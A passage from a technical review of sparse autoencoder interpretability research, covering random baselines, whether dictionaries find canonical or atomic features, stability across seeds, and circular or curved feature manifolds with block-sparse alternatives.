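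To test a real model, Korznikov and colleagues trained dictionaries of 73,728 latents on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. In some versions, they fixed the encoder or decoder directions at random values. In another, each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The table gives averages over three runs for batch TopK dictionaries with 160 active latents.

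| Dictionary | Variance explained | Concept detection, best latent | Concept detection, best five | Editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The dictionary kept near its random start scored 0.88 on automatic interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained one. On concept detection, guessing would score 0.50. The editing test changes one fact about something, such as the country a city is in, and checks whether other facts stay the same.

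Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines "match" full training, which slightly overstates the result. The closest scores on different tests come from different baselines, and no single baseline does well on all of them. In 30 comparisons across two models, full training was significantly better in all 30 on variance explained, in 21 on concept detection with one latent, and in 20 on editing. Still, a random encoder does strikingly well. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will track a concept by luck.

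A cosine limit of 0.8 is also fairly loose. A direction that keeps this cosine with its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any feature perpendicular to that point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The "starts with S" latent in the first-letter study matched its probe about this closely. Korznikov and colleagues also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which reduces the possible match to 0.31. Variance explained fell to 0.69, but concept detection fell only to 0.64 and editing to 0.68. The scores therefore depend surprisingly little on the decoder directions, which researchers usually take to be the features.

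Both controls further weaken the argument that interpretable latents are evidence of superposition, because latents can be easy to explain even when the network hasn't learned the features or the decoder hasn't found their directions. Korznikov and colleagues present their result as a criticism of the scores, not of sparse autoencoders in general, and Heap and colleagues don't deny that dictionaries find learned features in trained models.

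Tests that compare a latent with something outside the dictionary are less vulnerable to this problem. The first-letter study, for example, checked latents against a separate probe and the model's own answers. Heap and colleagues cite work on board games, where the position provides an independent check. In that work, dictionaries extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones.

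## Whether there is a smallest set of features

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that ever larger dictionaries would approach one ideal set of features. If such a set exists, one scale of analysis is privileged. Research from 2025 suggested that dictionaries don't approach one. According to a theory from October 2026, they do if they are large enough and researchers choose the right sparsity.

### Moving latents between dictionaries

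Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (none of its members divides into smaller parts). They worked mainly with eight dictionaries for the residual stream of GPT-2 small, with widths from 768 to 98,304.

To test completeness, they used a method called stitching, which adds a latent from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measures the change in reconstruction error. Let r be the part of an activation vector that the smaller dictionary fails to explain, and let the added latent have strength z and a direction d of length 1. Leaving aside the constant vectors, the squared error changes by

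|r − zd|² − |r|² = z² − 2z(r · d).

The new latent therefore helps if the component of the unexplained part, r, along d is greater than z/2. If the smaller dictionary already represents the same content, this component is small, and the stitched dictionary counts that content twice. Leask and colleagues call a latent novel if it adds missing information and a reconstruction latent if it mostly duplicates information the smaller dictionary already represents.

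Testing every combination would take too long, so they compared latents by cosine similarity instead. A latent counts as novel if its cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller dictionary is below a cutoff, which they set at 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma 2 2B after exploratory tests. By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest GPT-2 dictionary were novel compared with the smallest. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller dictionary had cosine similarities of only about 0.3. The smaller dictionary's error was 0.59 higher on inputs where this latent fired than on other inputs, while the larger dictionary's error was 0.29 higher.

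Reconstruction latents have to replace their counterparts in the smaller dictionary, not be added alongside them. Leask and colleagues linked all pairs of latents above the cutoff and swapped each connected group as a whole. They moved in stages from 768 latents to 12,288 by adding novel latents and then swapping groups, and both operations lowered the error on average. The swaps also reduced the number of active latents, because the larger dictionary described the same content more sparsely.

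Stitching shows that the smaller dictionaries are incomplete. This alone is not evidence against a canonical set, because that set could be larger than any of them.

### Latents made of other latents

Some reconstruction latents resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary, which suggested that they combined latents instead of splitting one. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can have six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, and represent a blue square with two. A larger dictionary can have nine latents, one for each combination, and represent the blue square with one. The nine latents contain no new information, but a sparsity penalty favours them.

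Leask and colleagues looked for such compounds by training a meta-SAE, a sparse autoencoder trained on the decoder directions of another sparse autoencoder. They reconstructed the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 sparse autoencoder from 2,304 meta-latents, with about four active per direction. The latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into meta-latents for science, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words starting with a capital E, and the latent for the Android operating system into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

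The researchers checked the decompositions by giving GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asking which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly 73 percent of the time, against 20 percent for random guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of similar size. When they replaced each meta-latent's direction with its closest match from an ordinary dictionary and retrained the encoder, reconstruction got only slightly worse.

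This is good evidence that latents in large dictionaries are often compounds, but much weaker evidence that no basic features exist. The colours and shapes in the illustration are basic features, and the larger dictionary combines them. The meta-latents need not be basic either. They come from another autoencoder with its own chosen width and sparsity, and they explain only 55 percent of the variance in the directions. Leask and colleagues say they are uncertain whether canonical units exist, and recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task.

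### Same data, different seeds

Uniqueness is easier to test. An autoencoder starts training from random weights set by a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK autoencoders, each with 32,768 latents, on an MLP in Pythia-160M. They used the same data in the same order and changed only the seed.

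The latents have no natural order, so Paulo and Belrose paired them with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine. They did this separately for the encoder and decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42 percent of the latents met this standard. With nine seeds, about 35 percent of a dictionary's latents appeared in none of the other eight. For dictionaries of 131,072 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, two seeds shared 30 percent.

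Some of the unshared latents were interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a description of it predicted its activity well. A single training run can therefore miss features that researchers would want to find. Agreement between runs was lower for wider dictionaries and for those with more active latents, and higher with longer training. Older autoencoders with an L1 penalty also agreed more than TopK ones.

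Such a mismatch has several possible causes. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that as the amount of data grows, a dictionary trained on a random fraction of it converges to the same latents as one trained on all of it if four conditions hold: both dictionaries have the same objective, the samples represent the data well, training finds the best solution, and only one set of latents is best. Only a failure of the last condition would mean that the objective has no unique best set.

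The amount of training data affects which latents a dictionary learns. Ghosh and colleagues compared small training runs on Gemma 2 2B with a reference run on 500 million tokens. The share of strictly matched latents was 2 percent after 5 million tokens and 29 percent after 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at these sizes, so a dictionary can reconstruct activations well long before its individual latents stabilize.

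But more data doesn't completely remove the disagreement. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 latents on GPT-2, changing only the initialisation. They called a latent stable if a direction with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7 appeared in at least 95 percent of the other dictionaries, and unstable if such a direction appeared in at most 5 percent. About 52 percent of the latents were stable and 10 percent unstable. When they increased training to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share levelled off at about 8 percent.

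Removing the stable latents damaged both reconstruction and next-token prediction far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable latents fired less often and more often responded to superficial patterns such as fragments of words. In a GPT-2 with random weights, a far smaller share of latents was stable. Agreement between seeds therefore distinguishes trained networks from random ones, which automatic interpretability scores often fail to do.

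Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that many unstable latents come from dividing the same subspace in different ways. They built artificial data in 32 dimensions from 80 features with general directions and 20 features whose directions all lay in one plane. Dictionaries trained with different seeds recovered the first 80 features almost perfectly. They also recovered the plane, but each divided it differently, and a latent in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the other dictionaries.

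In GPT-2, the main directions spanned by one dictionary's unstable latents also accounted well for the unstable latents of other dictionaries. However, the unstable latents spread over roughly 60 percent of the dimensions, compared with 80 percent for stable ones. Agreement on such a large subspace is less striking than agreement on a plane, and it does not show that every unstable latent has this cause.

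### The atomic theory

In the artificial data, the 20 features existed but the activations did not reveal them individually. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, start from an assumption that excludes such cases. Their postulate is a strict version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which a model's activation vector for every input x is exactly

f(x) = Az(x).

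The columns of A are M directions of length 1, called atoms. The entries of z(x) are the atoms' strengths, which are never negative, and at most K of them are above zero for any input. There is also a fixed number γ > 0 such that

|Av| ≥ γ|v|

for every list of numbers v with at most 2K nonzero entries.

The last condition ensures that the activations determine which atoms are present and with what coefficients. If two descriptions z and z′ gave the same activations, their difference would have at most 2K nonzero entries and A(z − z′) would be zero. The condition then implies that z = z′.

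Some of the earlier examples break this condition. In the toy model's pentagon, different combinations of features can give the same activations once two features can be active together. The same is true of the four objects in three dimensions once a picture can contain two of them. The postulate therefore assumes that the model has enough dimensions to keep different combinations of features distinct.

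The uniqueness theorem needs one more assumption, that the inputs are rich. Every set of K atoms must occur together, with strengths varied enough that the inputs don't all fall into a finite number of smaller subspaces. Suppose another dictionary, with M′ entries and at most K′ active at once, meets the same readability condition and also describes every input exactly. Peng and colleagues prove three things:

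- K′ cannot be smaller than K.
- If M′ = M and K′ = K, the two dictionaries are the same apart from the order of their entries.
- If M′ is smaller than M, then K′ is at least 2K.

For example, if a model has a million atoms with 20 active at once, a dictionary with even one entry fewer would need at least 40 active entries for some input. In this sense, the atoms are the smallest set of features that describes the model sparsely.

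The richness assumption rules out the blue-square dictionary, which uses one latent where the theorem requires two. That dictionary works only because no object has two colours and the strengths of an object's colour and shape are always in a fixed ratio. If blue could have strength 2 while square had strength 1, a single "blue square" latent would no longer be exact. Whether a real model has atoms in this sense therefore depends partly on how freely its features combine, which nobody has checked directly.

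### What a small dictionary recovers

Real dictionaries are inexact and probably much smaller than the full set of atoms. The recovery principle, the paper's main theorem, covers this case. Let p₁ ≥ p₂ ≥ … be the probabilities that each atom is active, from the most common to the rarest. For a dictionary with m latents, define the tail mass as

T(m) = p_{m+1} + p_{m+2} + … + p_M,

the total probability of the atoms beyond the m most common. The theorem guarantees that the dictionary recovers atom i whenever

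p_i ≥ C · T(m).

The constant C doesn't depend on m or M. "Recovers" means that one latent has nearly the same direction as the atom and, above some threshold, fires on nearly the same inputs. The theorem assumes that the dictionary allows K active latents and that its error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible. It also assumes that no atom always appears with another and that the atoms' strengths vary.

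The proof starts with a dictionary that keeps the m most common atoms and drops the others. Its average squared error is at most K · T(m), so a well-trained dictionary's error can't be much higher. Misrepresenting a common atom i would add error roughly in proportion to p_i, the atom's frequency. If p_i is far above T(m), a dictionary with such a low error can't be misrepresenting that atom.

The guarantee is weak in practice. Suppose p_i is proportional to 1/i² and there are far more atoms than latents. The tail mass is then roughly proportional to 1/m, so the theorem covers atoms up to about i = √(m/C). Even with C = 1, which is lower than the proof allows, it covers only about 64 atoms for a dictionary of 4,096 latents and 362 for one of 131,072. In simulations with known atoms, Peng and colleagues found that trained dictionaries recovered a much larger share than this, so the bound is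 probably far from tight.

A child feature that never occurs without its parent breaks one of the assumptions, so a further theorem covers hierarchies. It considers families of one parent and two children, with exactly one child active whenever the parent is. A dictionary of m latents recovers all three members of a family if the parent's probability is at least a constant times the tail mass beyond the m/3 most common families. It recovers when each feature is active, but not necessarily its direction, because for any λ ≥ 0

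z_p a_p + z_c a_c = (z_p + λz_c)a_p + z_c(a_c − λa_p),

where p stands for the parent and c for the child. Both sides give the same activations, and the parent and child strengths are above zero on the same inputs.

A negative λ would produce feature absorption. The theorem's assumption that the child is sometimes stronger than the parent rules this out, because a large enough absorption would then make the parent's adjusted strength negative. In the "short" example, parent and child always had equal strength, so full absorption was possible. The two results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about the data.

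### Testing the predictions

The theory predicts that many latents in a small dictionary also appear in every larger one, that dictionaries trained on different data share latents, and that large enough dictionaries contain both parents and children. Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. Both are embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, mainly for search. They trained TopK dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on about 90 million texts, increasing the number of active latents from 32 in the smallest to 128 in the largest.

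A direction counted as persistent if one-to-one matching paired it, in every larger dictionary, with a direction whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. At width 4,096, 73 percent of the Gemini directions and 69 percent of the Nemotron directions were persistent. The Gemini dictionaries were also compared with copies trained from another seed.

| Width | Persistent, Gemini | Persistent, Nemotron | Matched in another seed, Gemini |
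|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59% | 51% | 92% |
| 4,096 | 73% | 69% | 87% |
| 32,768 | 48% | 39% | 54% |

The often-quoted 70 percent is thus the highest persistent share among these three widths. At 32,768 the share is much lower, even though only two larger dictionaries remain to be matched. However, the *number* of persistent Gemini directions grows from 303 to 2,974 to 15,881. The recovery principle predicts a growing core of this kind, but not what share of a dictionary it should make up. Persistent directions also tended to be more common than others, especially in the wider dictionaries, as the theory predicts.

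In the test across training data, Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on five mixtures of texts, including one based on Wikipedia and one without it. Pairs of dictionaries shared between 26 and 59 percent of their directions. For comparison, they used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. At most 15 percent of PCA directions matched, and typically only about 1 percent did. PCA is a fairly easy baseline to beat, though, since it is known to depend heavily on the data. The seed results are more informative because they indicate that some mismatch would have occurred even with identical data, so differences between the texts cannot explain all of it.

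The hierarchies came from the first letters of words, the locations of cities and the classification of species. For each category, the researchers found the single latent that best detected it on half of the examples, then scored that latent on the other half. At every level of each hierarchy, the average score was highest at a width of 65,536 or 131,072.

In the letter test, some parent features disappeared at middle widths and returned at larger ones. The table shows how often the best Gemini latent for "starts with a" fired on words with four different beginnings.

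| Width | Active latents | "ab" | "ah" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 24% | 100% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 95% | 100% | 93% | 98% |

At width 2,048, separate latents had taken over "ab", "ap" and "as". The "ab" latent's direction was roughly 0.85 times the largest dictionary's "ab" direction plus 0.36 times its "a" direction. Earlier work on absorption found the same pattern, but here the parent latent, "a", reappeared.

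But the number of active latents changed along with the width. When Peng and colleagues trained the smaller dictionaries with 128 active latents too, the dip disappeared. They conclude that feature splitting may result mainly from allowing too few active latents. The parent's return is therefore weak evidence about width, since the larger number of active latents could explain it, but it does support the earlier finding that low L0 makes dictionaries mix features.

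### Molecules and the word "transform"

Peng and colleagues explain why the parent latent disappears using molecules, which are latents that mix several atoms. Suppose that "pet", "cat" and "dog" are perpendicular atoms, and that every input contains "pet" and one of the two animals, each at strength 1. With one latent, the best direction is proportional to 2 pet + cat + dog. It fires on every pet, equally for cats and dogs, and leaves a squared error of ½. With two latents, pet + cat and pet + dog, the reconstruction is exact, but no latent fires on all pets. With three latents, the dictionary can store each atom separately, and the "pet" latent returns.

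The third latent doesn't lower the error in this example, though, and it doubles the number of active latents from one to two. Separating the atoms lowers the error only if their strengths vary. For an input with pet at strength 2 and dog at strength 1, the pet + dog molecule again leaves a squared error of ½, while separate atoms reconstruct the input exactly. Separating the atoms requires a wide enough dictionary, enough active latents, and data in which the atoms' strengths vary.

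One example of such a mixture is a latent in the Gemini dictionary of width 4,096. It fires on the word "transform", a question about whether Autobots are stronger than Decepticons (robots in the *Transformers* films), electrical transformers, and instructions for reflecting and shifting a graph. Anyone who looked only at this dictionary would call the latent polysemantic.

Peng and colleagues rebuilt its direction from the 131,072 directions of the largest dictionary. Their method picks the direction that best matches what remains, refits all the coefficients, and repeats until the squared error is below 0.05. This took 17 directions, and the result had a cosine of 0.975 with the original. The five largest positive coefficients belonged to latents with these apparent meanings:

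| Latent at width 131,072 | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| the word "transform" and its relatives | 0.68 |
| the *Transformers* franchise | 0.20 |
| change in general | 0.17 |
| electrical transformers | 0.16 |
| mathematical transformations such as rotations | 0.06 |

The fit is far too good to be chance, since 17 steps of this kind with 131,072 random directions would explain only about an eighth of a direction in 3,072 dimensions. The finer latents also respond separately. On the Autobots question, the franchise latent fires at 0.24, the electrical one at 0.03 and the other three not at all. On a definition of an electrical transformer, the electrical latent fires most strongly, at 0.30, though the "transform" latent also fires, at 0.17.

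In this case the entanglement clearly depends on the scale of analysis. The embedding model and its activations stay the same, but the meanings are mixed in a dictionary of 4,096 latents and largely separate in one of 131,072. However, this is a selected example, and the researchers chose the illustrative texts by hand. The list above also omits 12 of the 17 terms, including any with negative coefficients, so "five meanings added together" is a simplification.

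The molecular account predicts that related latents become less similar once their shared atom has its own latent. For latents that detect beginnings such as "ab" and "ap", the median cosine between pairs fell from 0.14 at width 32,768 to 0.01 at width 131,072. The number of active latents also doubled between the two dictionaries, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of width either.

### How strong the case for atoms is

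All these tests use embedding models. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the residual stream of ordinary language models next. An embedding summarises a whole text for comparison with other texts, while a residual stream also carries information that later layers need to predict the next token. Features that behave like atoms in embeddings might therefore not do so in a residual stream.

Peng and colleagues also use the largest dictionary's latents as "proxy atoms", since nobody can observe the true atoms. Some of these latents could be molecules that would split in a dictionary of a million latents. The seed results give some reason to expect this, since only 54 percent of the Gemini directions at width 32,768 had a match in another seed. The researchers report no such comparison at 131,072, but if two of the largest dictionaries differed in many of their latents, at least one would contain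 directions that are not atoms.

The threshold of 0.7 is a more basic problem, because an even mixture of two perpendicular atoms has a cosine of 1/√2, or about 0.707, with each of them. A molecule made equally of "pet" and "dog" would therefore count as persistent if every larger dictionary contained a pure "dog" latent. Matches this close hardly ever occur by chance in thousands of dimensions, so persistence shows that dictionaries of different sizes find related directions, but not that they find the same atom. Peng and colleagues also matched latents by when they fire, requiring a correlation of at least 0.7. At width 4,096, this gave 60 percent for Gemini and 66 percent for Nemotron.

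About 30 percent of directions at that width don't persist even by the looser test. Under the theory, these could be molecules that later split, but 13 percent of the Gemini directions also had no match in a second dictionary of the same width. In the simulations, where the atoms certainly exist, more than 90 percent of latents persisted by activation at the correct sparsity, even with a stricter threshold of 0.8. Real dictionaries fall well short of that, possibly because of the wrong sparsity, imperfect training, or activations that don't fit the postulate.

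This flexibility makes the theory hard to refute. Nobody knows K or M for a real model, so a defender of the theory can always attribute a failed prediction to a dictionary that was too narrow or had too few active latents. Raising the number of active latents doesn't improve every result. When Peng and colleagues raised it from 32 to 128 at width 4,096, the parent letters returned, but persistence fell from 73 to 59 percent for Gemini and from 69 to 64 percent for Nemotron. Paulo and Belrose, and Gerasimov and colleagues, also found less agreement between seeds when more latents were active. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspected that one setting may be too low for some features and too high for others.

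### How far the two sides conflict

Much of the evidence fits both views. If a dictionary of 1,536 latents kept all 768 latents from a smaller dictionary and filled the rest with new atoms, 768 would be novel. Leask and colleagues counted 657 novel latents. Their compound latents are much the same as molecules, and both groups explain them by the pressure to use few active latents. Both also agree that a typical dictionary today is neither complete nor made only of basic features.

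Researchers disagree about what happens as dictionaries grow. Leask and colleagues think that simply training larger ones is unlikely to produce a canonical set, and Paulo and Belrose write that dictionaries seem to diverge with scale. Peng and colleagues expect molecules to split into stable atoms if sparsity also increases appropriately. Their comparison across seeds can support either description, because as width grew from 512 to 32,768, the share of matching directions fell from 92 to 54 percent while their number rose from 470 to 17,856.

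The atomic theory better explains why so many latents recur, and the random-network control shows that much of this stability comes from training. But a stable core does not establish that there is a complete set of atoms. The unstable latents may be rare atoms that need more data, or they may lie in subspaces where no division is better than another, as in the artificial plane. In the second case, a larger dictionary would still divide the same region differently with each seed.

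Comparing several seeds at the largest widths, with sparsity fixed and a threshold strict enough to exclude even mixtures, would help separate these possibilities. The comparison would still provide more evidence about dictionaries than about the model's computation. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features by strength, and the strongest claims require changing a feature and measuring the effect on behaviour. Nobody has yet shown that intervening on persistent latents predicts a language model's behaviour better than intervening on the molecules they replace.

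## Features that fill curves and subspaces

In the atomic theory, every basic feature is a single direction with a strength. This works for a property such as "mentions a dog", which can be absent, weak or strong, but it works less well for the days of the week because they form a cycle, with Monday as close to Sunday as to Tuesday. If a network represents the days as a circle in a plane, no single direction captures them, and a dictionary of directions has to split the circle into pieces. Researchers call a smooth curve or surface like this a manifold.

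### Tiling a circle

Suppose one property produces activations all around a circle of radius 1. Four latents pointing right, up, left and down can rebuild every point exactly, but most points need two of them, and training favours using fewer.

With n evenly spaced latents, neighbours are 360/n degrees apart and have a cosine of cos(360°/n). If only one latent may be active, the nearest one gives the best reconstruction, with an average squared error of

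½ − (n/4π) sin(2π/n).

If two may be active, the latents on either side of a point rebuild it exactly. Their strengths, which an L1 penalty adds up, have an average total of

(n/π) tan(π/n).

| Latents | Spacing | Cosine of neighbours | Error with one active | Total strength with two active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 0 | 0.182 | 1.273 |
| 8 | 45° | 0.707 | 0.050 | 1.055 |
| 24 | 15° | 0.966 | 0.006 | 1.006 |
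| 100 | 3.6° | 0.998 | 0.0003 | 1.0003 |

A larger dictionary does better on both measures, but the gains soon become tiny, and neighbouring latents become almost identical. The network holds the same two-dimensional object in every row, yet counting the latents in the last row would give 100 features in two dimensions, which looks like extreme superposition.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained autoencoders with an L1 penalty on such a circle and saw this tiling. The loss kept falling slightly as the number of latents on the circle grew, until there were dozens.

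### Days of the week

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for circles in real models. Any two directions span a plane, so they first needed a test for whether a plane holds one feature or two. They call a feature reducible if, after some rotation and shift of the axes, it splits into two parts that are either statistically independent, like latitude and longitude, or never active together, like dog breeds that each have their own direction. A full circle is irreducible because, however you rotate the axes, knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other, and no straight line contains more than two of the points.

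Real activations never meet such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues used two scores. The first is the lowest mutual information between the two coordinates over all rotations, where mutual information measures how much knowing one coordinate reduces uncertainty about the other. The second is the largest share of points that fits in a thin band around a line. A good candidate scores high on the first and low on the second.

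They then grouped the latents of a GPT-2 dictionary into 1,000 clusters by similarity, rebuilt the activations from one cluster at a time, and scored the results. The clusters for days of the week, years of the twentieth century and months ranked 9th, 15th and 28th. In each cluster, the days, years or months lay in order around a circle. Days and months also formed circles in Mistral 7B, another language model.

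Engels and colleagues tested whether models use these circles by giving them problems such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral solved 31 of 49 weekday problems and 125 of 144 month problems. They then moved the circular part of the activation to the position of a different day and replaced everything else with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. When they tried positions inside and outside the circle, Mistral's answer depended on the angle. GPT-2 also has the circles but solved only 8 of the 49 weekday problems, so finding a circle doesn't show that a model calculates with it.

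The interventions moved activations from one day to another, so they do not show whether positions between days mean anything. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday, and took this as a sign that the model represents time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found the same kind of shift in Llama 3.1 8B, but clock times shifted activations by at most about 6°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour for an event by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large move in a direction outside the plane changed it by one to two hours.

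Gupta and colleagues also moved activations around the ring in equal steps at layer 2. The model's output barely changed near each day and changed quickly in between, as if there were seven separate states. At layer 28, close to the output, the response was smoother, so how continuous the ring looks depends on which layer researchers intervene on.

If there are only seven states, seven is a natural number of latents to stop at. If they were evenly spaced, the cosine between neighbours would be 0.62, and further latents would mostly divide regions that contain no activations. Seven points are also less clearly irreducible than a full circle, because a line through two of them contains two sevenths of the activations if the days are equally common. However, Gupta and colleagues studied a concept that has only seven values, and they leave continuous concepts such as colour for later work.

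### Counting the characters in a line

The number of characters in a line of text can take many more values. In text with a fixed line width, a language model must predict a line break when the next word won't fit, so it has to track how much of the line is full. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, does this.

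The researchers found ten latents that each fired over a range of character counts, such as 35 to 55, with about two active at a time. They also averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages traced a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95 percent of its variation. The ten latents alone reproduced the curve closely, with slight kinks near the latents' directions. When the researchers removed the six-dimensional subspace, the model got much worse at predicting line breaks but not other tokens. Inserting the six-dimensional pattern for a different count changed where the model broke the line.

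The model stores the count along a curve rather than along a single direction, even though a linear probe could predict it with an R² of 0.985. A single direction would make it hard to compare the count with the line width, because attention compares things with dot products. The dot product of two single numbers is their product, which grows with both instead of peaking when they match. With curves, an attention head can rotate one to line up with the other, so that the dot product peaks when the line is nearly full.

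The curve also has to fit into few dimensions. In 150 dimensions, each count could resemble its neighbours and be perpendicular to all the others. In six dimensions, the similarity between two counts falls below zero as the difference between them grows, then rises above zero again. Gurnee and colleagues call this "ringing" and describe it as interference from another point of view. In Ivanov and colleagues' terms, the overlap between nearby counts is structural, while the ringing is closer to incidental interference.

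Gurnee and colleagues treat the ten latents and the curve as two valid descriptions of the same thing. Latents are easier to find automatically, but they break the model into many small pieces and interactions, which the researchers call a "complexity tax". Describing the curve directly avoids this but takes a lot of work and requires guessing which quantity the model tracks. *chasing the counting manifold in open llms*, a follow-up on open models, also found latents that respond most strongly at particular positions, and reports that automatic labels often miss their role in counting.

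The character-count latents appeared in dictionaries of different sizes. Some split according to line width, but they did not divide endlessly. The circle calculation seems to exaggerate the problem, at least for this curve.

### How many latents a curve can absorb

Tiling would matter more if it used up latents that could have represented something else. Michaud and colleagues treat this as a budget problem. A dictionary has N latents to divide among the features. If feature i is active with probability p_i and contributes a loss of L_i(n_i) when it gets n_i latents, the best division minimises

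Σ_i p_i L_i(n_i), with Σ_i n_i = N.

A feature with a single direction needs only one latent, and a second doesn't help. Each added latent may slightly improve how well a curved feature is represented, so if the feature is common enough, it can be worth giving it a thousandth latent before giving a rare feature its first.

The outcome depends on two rates. Suppose that p_i is proportional to i^−(1+α), so a higher α means that features become rare more quickly. Suppose also that each feature's loss is proportional to n^−β, so a lower β means that the benefit of tiling runs out more slowly. If α is less than β, the number of features the dictionary finds grows in proportion to N. If β is less than α, it grows only as

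N^((1+β)/(1+α)).

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary ten times as large finds about five times as many features. Even one curved feature can greatly reduce the number found. In a simulation where only the most common feature was curved and β was far below α, a dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

Real values of α and β are hard to establish. For hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, Michaud and colleagues measured a β of about 0.05, and the loss kept falling up to at least 10,000 latents. But when the strength of the feature also varied, the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension, one for each end of each axis. For a circle, that means the four latents from the start of the example. Michaud and colleagues consider varying strength more realistic, and the strength of the circular features in GPT-2 did vary.

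A likely reason is that the encoder's threshold can't separate direction from strength. A latent with a threshold of 0.9 fires on points within 26° of its direction if they have strength 1, but within 63° if they have strength 2, so it isn't confined to a narrow slice of the circle. TopK dictionaries may behave differently, because they rank latents against one another, and the latent nearest in direction ranks first at any strength. Michaud and colleagues tested dictionaries with thresholds, so their reassuring result may not apply to TopK.

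To estimate α, they measured how quickly firing rates fall from common to rare latents in two published dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. The slopes were −0.57 and −0.74, which they interpreted as an α of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. But in their formula the slope is −(1+α), so these slopes would make α negative. The estimate also assumes that each latent matches one feature, which would be false if tiling occurs.

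A more direct test is to look for latents that crowd together. Michaud and colleagues found that few latents in the Gemma dictionaries had a very high cosine similarity with a neighbour. Some dictionaries had between 10 and 100 latents with a similarity above 0.97, but in the one they examined closely, the near-copies were all dead. In a dictionary for InceptionV1, a meaningful fraction of latents had very close neighbours, though these could be duplicates, which an L1 penalty does little to prevent. The Gemma result is some evidence against large-scale tiling in that model, but Michaud and colleagues leave the question open.

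### Blocks of directions

Another response is to change the unit. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, replace single latents with blocks of b directions. The encoder gives each block g a list of b numbers, z_g, and keeps only the k blocks whose lists have the greatest length |z_g|. The decoder then computes

x̂ = Σ_g z_g D_g,

where the rows of D_g are the block's directions. The length of z_g shows how strongly the feature is present, and its position within the block shows which value the feature has. A block with b = 2 can hold a whole circle, and using it counts as one active unit wherever the point lies.

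Specifying what is active takes fewer bits this way. With 1,000 blocks of three directions and ten blocks active, identifying the active blocks takes about 78 bits. An ordinary dictionary with the same 3,000 directions and 30 active latents needs about 239 bits. Fel and colleagues measured the total description length for the activations of DINOv3, a vision model, including the numbers inside each block and the remaining error. Blocks of two to four directions gave the shortest descriptions. When blocks had 16 directions available, the average block used only about three.

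On artificial data built from known shapes such as lines, circles and spheres, the block dictionaries recovered individual features with an R² of 0.93 to 0.97, compared with 0.53 for an ordinary TopK dictionary. In InceptionV1, curve-detecting neurons and ordinary latents each respond to a narrow range of orientations, whereas one block covered all orientations. Most of the block's variation came from three patterns that repeat once, twice and three times as a curve turns through 360°. A neuron that reads only the second pattern responds equally to two opposite orientations. It would look polysemantic in a list of the orientations it responds to, although it reads one simple part of the curve representation.

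Fel and colleagues also found a DINOv3 block that tracked how much sunlight fell on an object, and it did so across twelve computer-generated scenes with different objects. They conclude that the many separate curve latents in InceptionV1 come from the dictionary and not the network. But they doubt that fixed blocks suit language or video, where features may have hierarchies or change over time.

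Blocks can split features too. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) tested blocks on 128 artificial features, half straight and half curved. The average R² was 0.77, compared with 0.36 for an ordinary dictionary. When a feature split, two blocks almost always held different, nearly perpendicular parts of it. Features split even when there were as many blocks as features. With eight active blocks allowed for four active features, every feature split.

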